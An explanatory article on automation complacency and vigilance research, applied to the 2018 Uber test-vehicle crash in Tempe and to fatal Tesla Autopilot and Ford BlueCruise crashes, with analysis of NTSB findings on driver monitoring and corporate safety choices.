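# Automation complacency in partially automated driving and the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

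## Why people are poor at watching automation that rarely fails

Automation complacency occurs when a person supervising an automated system monitors it inadequately, typically because it rarely fails. The idea comes from aviation, where by the early 1980s researchers worried that pilots relied too heavily on cockpit automation. Many cars now steer and control their own speed, and their makers count on the driver to notice when the car gets something wrong. Companies testing driverless cars have relied on people in the same way, including Uber, whose test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

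For long stretches the car drives well and the supervisor only watches. When the car makes an error, often without warning, the supervisor has a few seconds to see the hazard, realise that the car won't avoid it, and brake or steer.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In a Level 2 car (partial automation), the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to intervene. In a Level 3 car, the system drives, but a person must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped part of one city, and brings the car to a safe stop if a problem occurs, so nobody has to watch.

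The owner of a Level 2 car and the safety driver of a test vehicle have much the same monitoring task. The owner is an unsupervised member of the public, usually with no special training. The safety driver is an employee, whose employer can provide training, limit shifts and film the driver, in a vehicle whose developers are aiming for Level 4 but haven't reached it. According to the NTSB's official report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's operators had to monitor the road and the software, hover with their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, log unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

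The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates crashes, determines their probable causes and issues recommendations, which it can't enforce. It doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in civil suits for damages. A separate agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regulates vehicles by setting safety standards, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. In two earlier crashes of Level 2 cars, the NTSB cited "overreliance" on automation, its term for depending on a system beyond what it can do and failing to monitor it.

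People supervising automation can fail in two ways. The first, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, is that long watching makes people worse at spotting rare events, whatever they think of the equipment. For example, a driver might stare at the road for forty minutes and fail to register a stalled truck. The second is complacency, in which people trust the equipment and so put their attention elsewhere. A complacent driver might start reading email at the wheel because the car has driven without trouble so far.

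### Watching for a long time

Research on the vigilance decrement began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airborne radar operators were failing to spot German submarines, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025). Mackworth built a laboratory version of the operators' task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second, and participants had to report each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

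Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes experiments in which some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between. Performance dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but the break restored it completely. Hemmerich and colleagues place the steep part of the drop within the first half-hour, but both accounts put it early in a two-hour watch. In one two-hour version, a telephone message after an hour urged the participant to try harder, and detection improved sharply. In another, telling participants in advance about a "danger zone" in which to expect more signals had no effect.

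Those last two results look inconsistent. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, class the telephone call as an interruption, alongside rest breaks. Mackworth's watchers did better with interruptions and feedback on their performance, but not when they were urged to be especially attentive. That is discouraging for safety plans that rely mainly on telling drivers to pay attention.

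Researchers still disagree about what changes in the observer. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity (d′) from the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between signals and non-signals as the observer perceives them. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal. Observers miss more signals if d′ falls or the criterion gets stricter, and experiments since 1963 have produced evidence for both. A third possibility is that the observer stops paying attention for a while.

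Lapses of that kind can be mistaken for lost sensitivity. An attentive observer who reports 90 percent of signals and wrongly reports 2 percent of non-signals has a d′ of about 3.3. If the same observer pays no attention for a third of the watch, the rates fall to 60 percent and 1.3 percent, and the usual formula gives a d′ of about 2.5, although the observer is just as sensitive when attentive. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses and false-alarm rates close to zero can both produce spurious declines in sensitivity, but they think it would be wrong to dismiss every such decline. One recent study reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but later work with the same method confirmed only the changes in criterion and lapses.

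A driver with a stricter criterion sees a shape at the roadside and waits to be sure, while a driver whose attention has lapsed may not see it at all. Making the hazard easier to recognise won't necessarily help the second driver.

The size of the decline is also unsettled. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, lapses increased over time, but the effects on people's responses were modest and partly cancelled out. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, argue that the decline is much larger. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes, often with effect sizes (partial eta squared) above 0.70. They take that figure to show that time on task accounts for most of the variation in performance.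 This overstates the result, because partial eta squared excludes variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people, so a small but very consistent drop can produce a high value. The early onset is the more useful finding, since many car journeys last longer than 15 minutes.

### Looking at something else

The classic demonstration of complacency is an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 participants worked on a simple computer flight simulation. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes in detail what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 adult participants.

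Each participant had three jobs at once. Two were manual throughout: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, and keeping two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. The third was to watch four gauges for pointers that drifted off centre, and a computer did most of this job. When it caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice and press a key. There were 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block.

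Half the participants had automation with constant reliability. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 percent) for some of them and 9 of the 16 (56.25 percent) for the others. For the remaining participants, reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly. From the second block on, people with variable automation caught significantly more of the computer's failures, and after the fourth their detection rate exceeded 80 percent. The rate for people with constant automation stayed low. According to the 1993 paper, the groups diverged at about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

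Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and similar encounters reinforce that view. The view is less likely to become fixed if the automation keeps changing. But trust alone wasn't enough to cause misses. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not reliability varied, but missed failures when other work competed for their attention.

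Among people whose computer had constant reliability, those whose computer caught 87.5 percent of faults were not significantly worse at catching its failures than those whose computer caught 56.25 percent. The experiment therefore shows that constant reliability leads to complacency, but not that higher reliability does. Even the higher setting was far less reliable than any car that could be sold.

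The NTSB relies on older vigilance research for the stronger claim that detection gets poorer as failures get rarer. *Death By Uber 3*, Green's critical commentary on the Tempe case, describes a 2020 driving simulator study by Fu and colleagues that also gives the claim some support. Participants supervised a car that braked for pedestrians. They stayed alert, reacted quickly and avoided collisions when the car sometimes missed a pedestrian. But when it failed once after braking correctly every time before, most of the cars hit the pedestrian.

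### The reliability paradox

If that pattern holds generally, improving the automation reduces the number of failures but makes the supervisor more likely to miss each one, because they get less practice at handling failures and have less reason to look. Whether the total number of missed failures rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a car that meets 1,000 hazards.

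| Failures of the automation | Share the supervisor misses | Hazards nobody handles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 50 | 30% | 15 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |

In this example, halving the failures from 100 to 50 leaves more hazards unhandled, because the supervisor's miss rate triples. Cutting failures to 10 leaves fewer unhandled, even though the supervisor now misses half of them. The total falls whenever failures shrink by a larger factor than the miss rate grows. After a tenfold cut from the first row, even a supervisor who missed every failure would leave only 10 hazards unhandled. The problem arises in the middle, where the system fails rarely enough that its supervisor stops paying attention but still often enough to need supervision. In the 1992 data, by contrast, the two constant-reliability subgroups had similar miss rates, so the better automation (two failures per block against seven)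 would have left fewer faults unhandled.

Counting failures per hazard can also make the car look safer than it is, because if people use the system for more of their driving, they can face more failures even as the rate falls.

Supervisors of automation lose skill as well as attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who rarely take manual control get worse at it. Yet they have to take over when something abnormal is happening, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may demand the greatest investment in training. By the same reasoning, Green predicts that people who learn to drive in automated cars will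 never acquire the skill.

### How much looking is enough?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, a related tendency to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to miss problems it doesn't flag. They argue that complacency arises largely because, under load, manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one. In a cockpit the competing tasks are usually part of the job, but a driver in a Level 2 car has no official second task, so attention goes to a phone or to daydreaming instead.

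Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had objected to much of this in 2000. Anyone with several things to watch must look away from each of them some of the time, so even a perfect monitor will miss some failures, and a miss alone doesn't prove complacency. To call someone complacent, an investigator would have to work out how often it is best to check the system, given how often it fails, how serious a miss would be and what else needs attention, and then show that the person checked less often. Otherwise the investigator is just blaming the operator when, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

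This objection partly applies to the 1993 experiment. The experimenters had told participants that the gauges were automated and that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the computer, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. But both groups had the same instructions, and the variable group caught more failures without doing any worse at the other two tasks. The constant group could therefore have monitored the gauges better with no measurable loss on the other tasks. Nobody calculated an optimal monitoring rate, but it's hard to see how the constant group could have been at it.

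The standard is stricter on the road. A car at 45 miles per hour covers 66 feet every second, a hazard can develop within a few seconds, and missing it can kill someone, while a driver gains very little by looking at a phone. The best rate of checking must therefore be close to continuous, even when the car almost never fails. Most drivers who look away for long would be complacent by Moray and Inagaki's test. The test would not show that people can keep up continuous checking for an hour, and much of the argument about blame depends on whether they can.

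Green calls complacency the inevitable result of passively monitoring a reliable system. That is too strong, because in laboratory experiments complacency disappeared when people had only one task and shrank when the automation's reliability varied. The NTSB quotes a NASA report that defines complacency as "self-satisfaction", which Green dismisses as folk psychology that explains nothing. This criticism is fair, since nobody can observe self-satisfaction and the experimental results can be explained without it.

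Sharpe and colleagues argue that the limits on attention may be biological, which would limit how much motivation and training can help, but they treat this as an open question. They still call passive monitoring of automation "perhaps the worst possible fit for human attentional architecture", and they would rather change the job by rotating operators between tasks, checking the operator's state, or having the automation hand back some of the work from time to time.

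A separate experiment in the 1992 report was an early test of returning an automated task to people. Parasuraman and colleagues had participants switch between manual and automated control of one task every ten minutes. Automating that task improved performance on some of the others, though the gain faded with practice, and participants returned to manual control with no lasting loss in performance. But while the task was automated, they noticed only a quarter to a half of the small errors the experimenters had planted in the computer's work.

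## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. She had covered the same test route more than 70 times, and the ADS had been driving for the 19 minutes before the crash.

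### The last six seconds

The ADS detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead, which was early enough to stop. But the software predicted an object's path partly from its class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Uber had not programmed it to predict by default that people might cross outside crosswalks, although Uber trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers, whom they encountered routinely.

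The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the ADS's logs and a camera facing the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; class "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) gives class "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class alternates between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path alternates between stationary and straight on in the next lane | Looking down |
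| 2.6 | Class changes to "bicycle"; predicted path is soon the next lane again | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Class "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Class "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering round her no longer possible; software withholds braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Software still withholding braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
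| 0.02 | ADS disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 miles per hour (mph) | |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The car had lost about 6 mph by the time it hit her, but only because it was slowing for a planned right turn.

Uber called the one-second delay in braking "action suppression". It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. If the hazard remained, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to.

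The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported an alert at that point, but according to the NTSB's final report, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The limits on braking also mattered. At 5 m/s³, the car would need 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. The Volvo's brakes could slow it much faster, at 0.92 g on that road according to Tempe police. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began, and stopping from 43 mph at 0.92 g takes about 68 feet. Allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to build up force, immediate full braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 14 mph.

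### Could an attentive operator have stopped?

Vasquez looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, once for 6.9 seconds. On the first lap, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

To work out what an attentive person could have done, the NTSB started from the point where the car came out of a curve, because drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own lane. That was 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the point of impact. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's. The car was doing 44.8 mph, or about 66 feet per second. Braking at 0.92 g slows a car by 29.6 feet per second every second, so the stopping distance is

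v² / 2a = 66² / (2 × 29.6) ≈ 74 feet.

That leaves 169 feet to travel before braking has to begin, which takes about 2.6 seconds.

The NTSB's figure is 1.9 seconds, which it appears to have calculated by subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop from the time until impact. Its other figure, 3.5 seconds from the ADS's first detection, fits this reading, since that detection came 5.6 seconds before impact. But the time until impact assumes that the car barely slows. A car braking to a halt travels only half as far as it would at full speed in the same time, so it takes longer to cover the same distance. The NTSB's method therefore understates the time available by about 0.7 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. A range of 2.6 to 4.2 seconds is more accurate, so the conclusion holds, and the operator would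 have had slightly more time than the NTSB estimated.

It also depends on how visible Herzberg was. She appears in the dashcam video only about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief initially said the crash would have been difficult for a human or an automated system to avoid. NTSB investigators who visited at the same hour found the road much better lit than it looks in the video. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving the Volvo could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The police concluded that Vasquez could have stopped 42 feet short of Herzberg and called the crash "entirely avoidable", according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022).

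Green objects that the police judged Vasquez by the reactions of people driving ordinary cars. Green cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to a vehicle pulling out from the side in about 0.9 seconds, and supervisors of an automated car in about 2.4 seconds. A supervisor that slow would have braked too late to stop if 1.9 seconds were available to react, the NTSB's figure, but just in time if 2.6 seconds were available. Someone who braked half a second too late would still have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph. Green concludes that even an operator who was watching the road would probably have failed to avoid the crash. These figures don't show that failure was probable, but they do show that an attentive supervisor would have had at most a few tenths of a second to spare.

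### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo had a factory-installed system that warns the driver of a pedestrian ahead and then brakes automatically. Uber set it to switch off whenever the ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The system sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the scenario on a closed course with a standard Volvo and a motorised dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before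 hitting it. The warning alone might have made Vasquez look up a second and a half sooner.

After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests Uber couldn't have done this earlier.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one behind the wheel and one in the passenger seat who logged events on a laptop. Uber then cut the crew to one person after installing a tablet that made logging easier. It told the NTSB the smaller crews let it run more cars. Some employees told Wired they had heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost was not a factor. Company leaders were telling operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine,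 who trained the operators, said solo driving was typically reserved for more mature software.

The second person had also helped keep the first off the phone. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, photographed something at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. The cabin video showed him still typing after the car started moving, which he didn't remember doing. Flavio Beltran took a picture of a plane's contrail, although he had designed the office poster warning operators not to touch their phones. Uber fired both men, and both told Wired they would never have done it with a colleague in the car.

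Uber had a camera pointed at every operator but seldom looked at the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban, and it retrained nine and fired nine. It usually checked only after someone had reported a possible offence, and it kept no record of checks that found nothing, so the true number of offenders was probably higher and their share of all operators can't be calculated. Vasquez's supervisor never reviewed video of her, and Uber had given her a performance bonus for the last quarter of 2017. Another supervisor told Wired that managers didn't want operators to think they were being spied on.

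Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers, urging them to put the second operator back and run far fewer cars.

### Complacency or a deliberate choice?

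The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that three failures by Uber contributed: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. A state committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum.

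The NTSB describes the 26.5-second look as deliberate distraction and Vasquez's distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". These descriptions are compatible, since someone can choose to look at a phone because dozens of uneventful laps have made it seem safe. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, explained her behaviour this way in a statement attached to the report.

Vasquez placed her phone in the console about 15 minutes before she set off, and a television show began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. A gradual loss of alertness during the drive can't explain either event. If the automation made her careless, it did so over the preceding months.

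The evidence that complacency led to Vasquez's distraction is indirect. The NTSB infers complacency largely from the distraction, then uses it to explain the distraction. Its report does not compare cabin video of her early laps, her shifts with a partner and her later solo shifts, which could have better tested whether she looked away more as the car proved reliable. The closest evidence comes from other operators, who told Wired that concentrating was easier when the cars made frequent, dramatic mistakes, and harder once the cars improved and the operators worked alone. Their accounts agree with laboratory research on reliable automation, but they are memories, and Uber had fired some of these operators for the same offence.

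On the website Visual Expert, Green accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by stressing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor's failure as the cause. This is only partly fair, because a cause can be predictable, and the NTSB faults Uber for not planning for this one. But Green has a point about how the NTSB ranks the causes. The crash required both an operator who looked away and a system that left everything to her, and the NTSB gives no argument for calling one the cause and the other a contribution.

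### One prosecution

Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows no touches in the last 19 minutes before the crash, although she could have looked at it without touching it. Hulu's records show that her account was streaming the talent show *The Voice* until a minute after the crash. The records don't prove that she was watching it, and the phone was out of the camera's view. Still, the evidence fits the NTSB's interpretation much better than her account.

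A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor announced that the state would not bring criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison, as ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The plea meant that no jury decided how much attention the law can require of a backup driver. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

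In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, as might happen to Uber's safety driver. The term comes from the crumple zone that protects people inside a car, but what a moral crumple zone protects is the technology and its makers' reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish's main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who were misled by their instruments, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who didn't understand what the plane was doing when the autopilot returned control to them. In the Uber case, Elish points out that press coverage shifted to the safety driver within days, and that the police chief had said early on that Uber was probably not at fault.

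One objection is that Vasquez had more control than the people in those examples. She had a working brake pedal and steering wheel and a clear view of the road, and she knew the rule against phones. Nobody had misled her about what the car was doing. When Wired asked Beltran whether his own lapse was so different, he said that hers was "going above and beyond not doing your job". The NTSB also did not protect the technology, since it directed most of its criticism at Uber.

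This reply shows that Vasquez was at fault, but it doesn't explain why prosecutors charged only her. Uber's managers chose to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, remove the second operator and leave the video unwatched, and they had time to consider those choices. A company insider told police that Uber was "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Elish's idea therefore describes who was punished better than it describes what caused the crash.

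### Supervising safety drivers since the crash

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber also ended action suppression, let the software brake hard even when it could not prevent a collision but could make it less severe, and raised the limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ on how quickly braking could increase. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the revised software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, since Uber's engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid.

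Other companies did not have to follow, but NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told them they could adopt a safety management system without having a crash first, Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber’s Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reported. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance asking for either a second operator or enhanced training in tests above 25 mph. Its permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there obtained one and used two operators. Arizona had changed nothing by November 2019, so other developers could still test there as Uber had.

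The NTSB (2019) issued its recommendations that December. It asked NHTSA to require every company testing automated vehicles to submit a safety assessment, which had been voluntary, and to judge whether the company's plans included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for a testing permit with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before granting it. It asked Uber to complete its safety management system, but a year later Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Regulators get those reports after a crash, but the NTSB had wanted them to examine beforehand how companies supervise their operators.

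When Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put its safety monitors in the front passenger seat instead of the driver's seat. They could order the car to stop but had no steering wheel or pedals. They had to watch the road as Vasquez did, with fewer ways to respond to what they saw. In Tempe, even someone with a foot over the brake would have had less than three seconds after the curve to notice Herzberg and start braking.

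## Fatal crashes in Tesla and Ford cars with partial automation

A partly automated car has to check its owner's attention itself, because the owner has no employer who could review cabin video, as Uber could have done with Vasquez. Tesla's early cars measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Ford's hands-free system uses a camera to track where the driver is looking. Fatal crashes have exposed weaknesses in both methods.

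### Checking for hands

Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, combines automatic steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was moving at 74 mph when a truck turned left across its path. The car went under the truck's trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. He had not braked or steered, and the car's sensors had not identified the truck as a hazard.

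Autopilot monitored the driver's engagement by measuring torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), if the car was traveling above 45 mph and detected no torque for between one and five minutes, it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel". If the driver still didn't respond, it chimed twice, the second time more loudly, then displayed a final message and slowed to a stop. The driver could restart the sequence at any point, and do so repeatedly, by touching the wheel.

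Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1 percent of the time. It displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but the driver always responded before the louder chime. Holding the wheel for three or four seconds at a time was enough to meet the monitoring system's requirements for the whole trip. His last action was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

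The Tesla driver did not respond to a large truck crossing an open road in clear daylight. This is better evidence of inattention than his hands being off the wheel, since he could still have been watching the road. Investigators found no sign that he was using a phone or laptop, although damage made the examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive. The NTSB named as probable causes the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

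Tesla says that it warns drivers and that they remain responsible. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and to use automatic steering only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The road near Williston had side turnings, yet the software would have let the car travel there at up to 90 mph. Tesla had the map data to tell the two kinds of road apart but chose to leave the restriction to the driver.

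Four months after the crash, Tesla shortened the wait before the first warning to two or three minutes at highway speeds. It also began disabling automatic steering after three rounds of warnings, for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the highway and a left-hand exit. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. During the last minute, the car detected his hands on the wheel three times, for 34 seconds in all, but not in the final six seconds. In the last three seconds, the car sped up from 62 mph because it was no longer following another vehicle, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

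According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the probable cause was that Autopilot steered the car out of its lane because of system limitations, and the driver did not respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. The report also lists Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

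Tesla said that the driver had about five seconds and 150 metres of unobstructed view of the barrier, and that the car had warned him earlier in the drive. Both points are accurate, but the warnings came more than 15 minutes before the crash and concerned his hands, not the barrier.

The two drivers' records show why steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. The Mountain View driver failed to react even though he had his hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute before the crash, compared with 1 percent of the trip for the Williston driver. A person can rest one hand on the wheel and play a game with the other. A driver who is watching closely may also produce no measurable torque if the forces from both hands cancel out.

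Two other Tesla crashes fit the pattern. In January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Culver City, California, injuring nobody. In March 2019, another drove under a trailer crossing its path in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the driver. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds earlier, far too recently to trigger a hands-off warning.

### Checking where the driver looks

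A camera pointed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention. Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, uses one. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, both at night and both involving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of an interstate highway, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

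Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and Ford wanted to avoid needless sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. The car also had automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the technology of the time to react to a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed, so in practice avoiding a stopped car depended on the driver.

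BlueCruise warned a driver who looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but any glance back, even for 0.2 seconds, restarted the timer. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2, and so spend 96 percent of the time not watching the road without getting a warning. At 75 mph, a car travels more than 500 feet in 4.8 seconds.

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

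The system had already warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead on a straight, lit road. Braking at 1 g, the rate the NTSB assumes for a car like this, he would have needed about 190 feet to stop. He therefore had roughly six seconds after the second warning to notice the Honda and start braking, but a brief glance at the road was enough to end the warning.

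In Philadelphia on 3 March, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. It pushed that car into a disabled one in front, and the drivers of both those cars died. The Ford's sensors detected a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and again neither the driver nor the car braked.

This time the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead throughout the last five seconds. A single image, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward and holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using other apps.

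Investigators tested whether the system would detect a driver looking at a phone in that position. They put a test driver in the same model, matched the seat, wheel and arm positions to the image, and asked him to look at markers on the windshield and dashboard and then at a phone. When he looked at the phone, held either upright or sideways, the system consistently recorded his gaze as "Front Windshield". It correctly recorded a look at the top of the dashboard as off the road. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

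The test shows that she could have used her phone without a warning, but not that she did. Other factors could also explain why she missed the stopped cars. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Her speed cut the time the stopped car could have been in view from 7.9 seconds to about 5, and a car that swerved out of her lane just before the crash may have shortened it more.

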